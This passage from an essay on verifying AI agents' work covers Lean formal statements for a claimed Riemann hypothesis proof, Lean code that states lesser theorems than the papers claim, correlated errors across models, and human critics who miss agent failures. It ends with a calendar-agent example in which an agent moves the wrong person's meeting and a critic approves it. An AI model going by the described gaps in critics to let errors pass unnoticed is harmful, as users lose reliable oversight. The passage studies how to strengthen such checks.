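No checker can establish the first point, that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Long before the proof existed, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement in Lean's main library, Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Two programs then compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the library's statement and found them identical. Experts had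 to understand only that statement, and software handled the 17 million lines.

Skipping this comparison can mislead readers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the Xena post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have such code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's checks could have concluded that Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture.

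An agent that writes its own formal requirement can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the calendar agent turns the request into the rule "the meeting with identifier `evt_302` must be on a free hour next week". A program can confirm that the result meets this rule, but `evt_302` is Sam Patel's meeting, so the rule is wrong if the user meant Sam Novak.

### People as critics, and misreadings they may share

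A human expert may catch errors that a second model would repeat, because the expert has knowledge and habits that don't come from the agent's training text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

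People also miss errors, particularly when the result looks nearly right. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful and found that eight had failed. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot.

An outside expert can be as uncertain as a model about what the user wanted. Suppose a user has Friday meetings with two people named Sam and asks an agent to "Move my Friday meeting with Sam to next week." The agent moves Sam Patel's meeting, which is the wrong one, and reports that it has moved a Friday meeting with Sam to Tuesday. A critic, human or not, that receives only the request and this report will approve because the two match. Even a critic that decides for itself which Sam the user meant may make the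 agent's choice again, for instance because Patel's meeting comes first in the list. If it would choose Patel 70% of the time regardless of what the agent did, it will approve the wrong move 70% of the time.

The critic is even less likely to detect the problem if it receives the agent's summary of the task, because a summary such as "Move Sam Patel's meeting to next week" is no longer ambiguous. A developer should therefore give the critic the user's original words and what the calendar returned, and ask it which other meetings the request could refer to. The critic still can't determine which Sam the user meant, but it may detect that there are two and have the agent ask the user.
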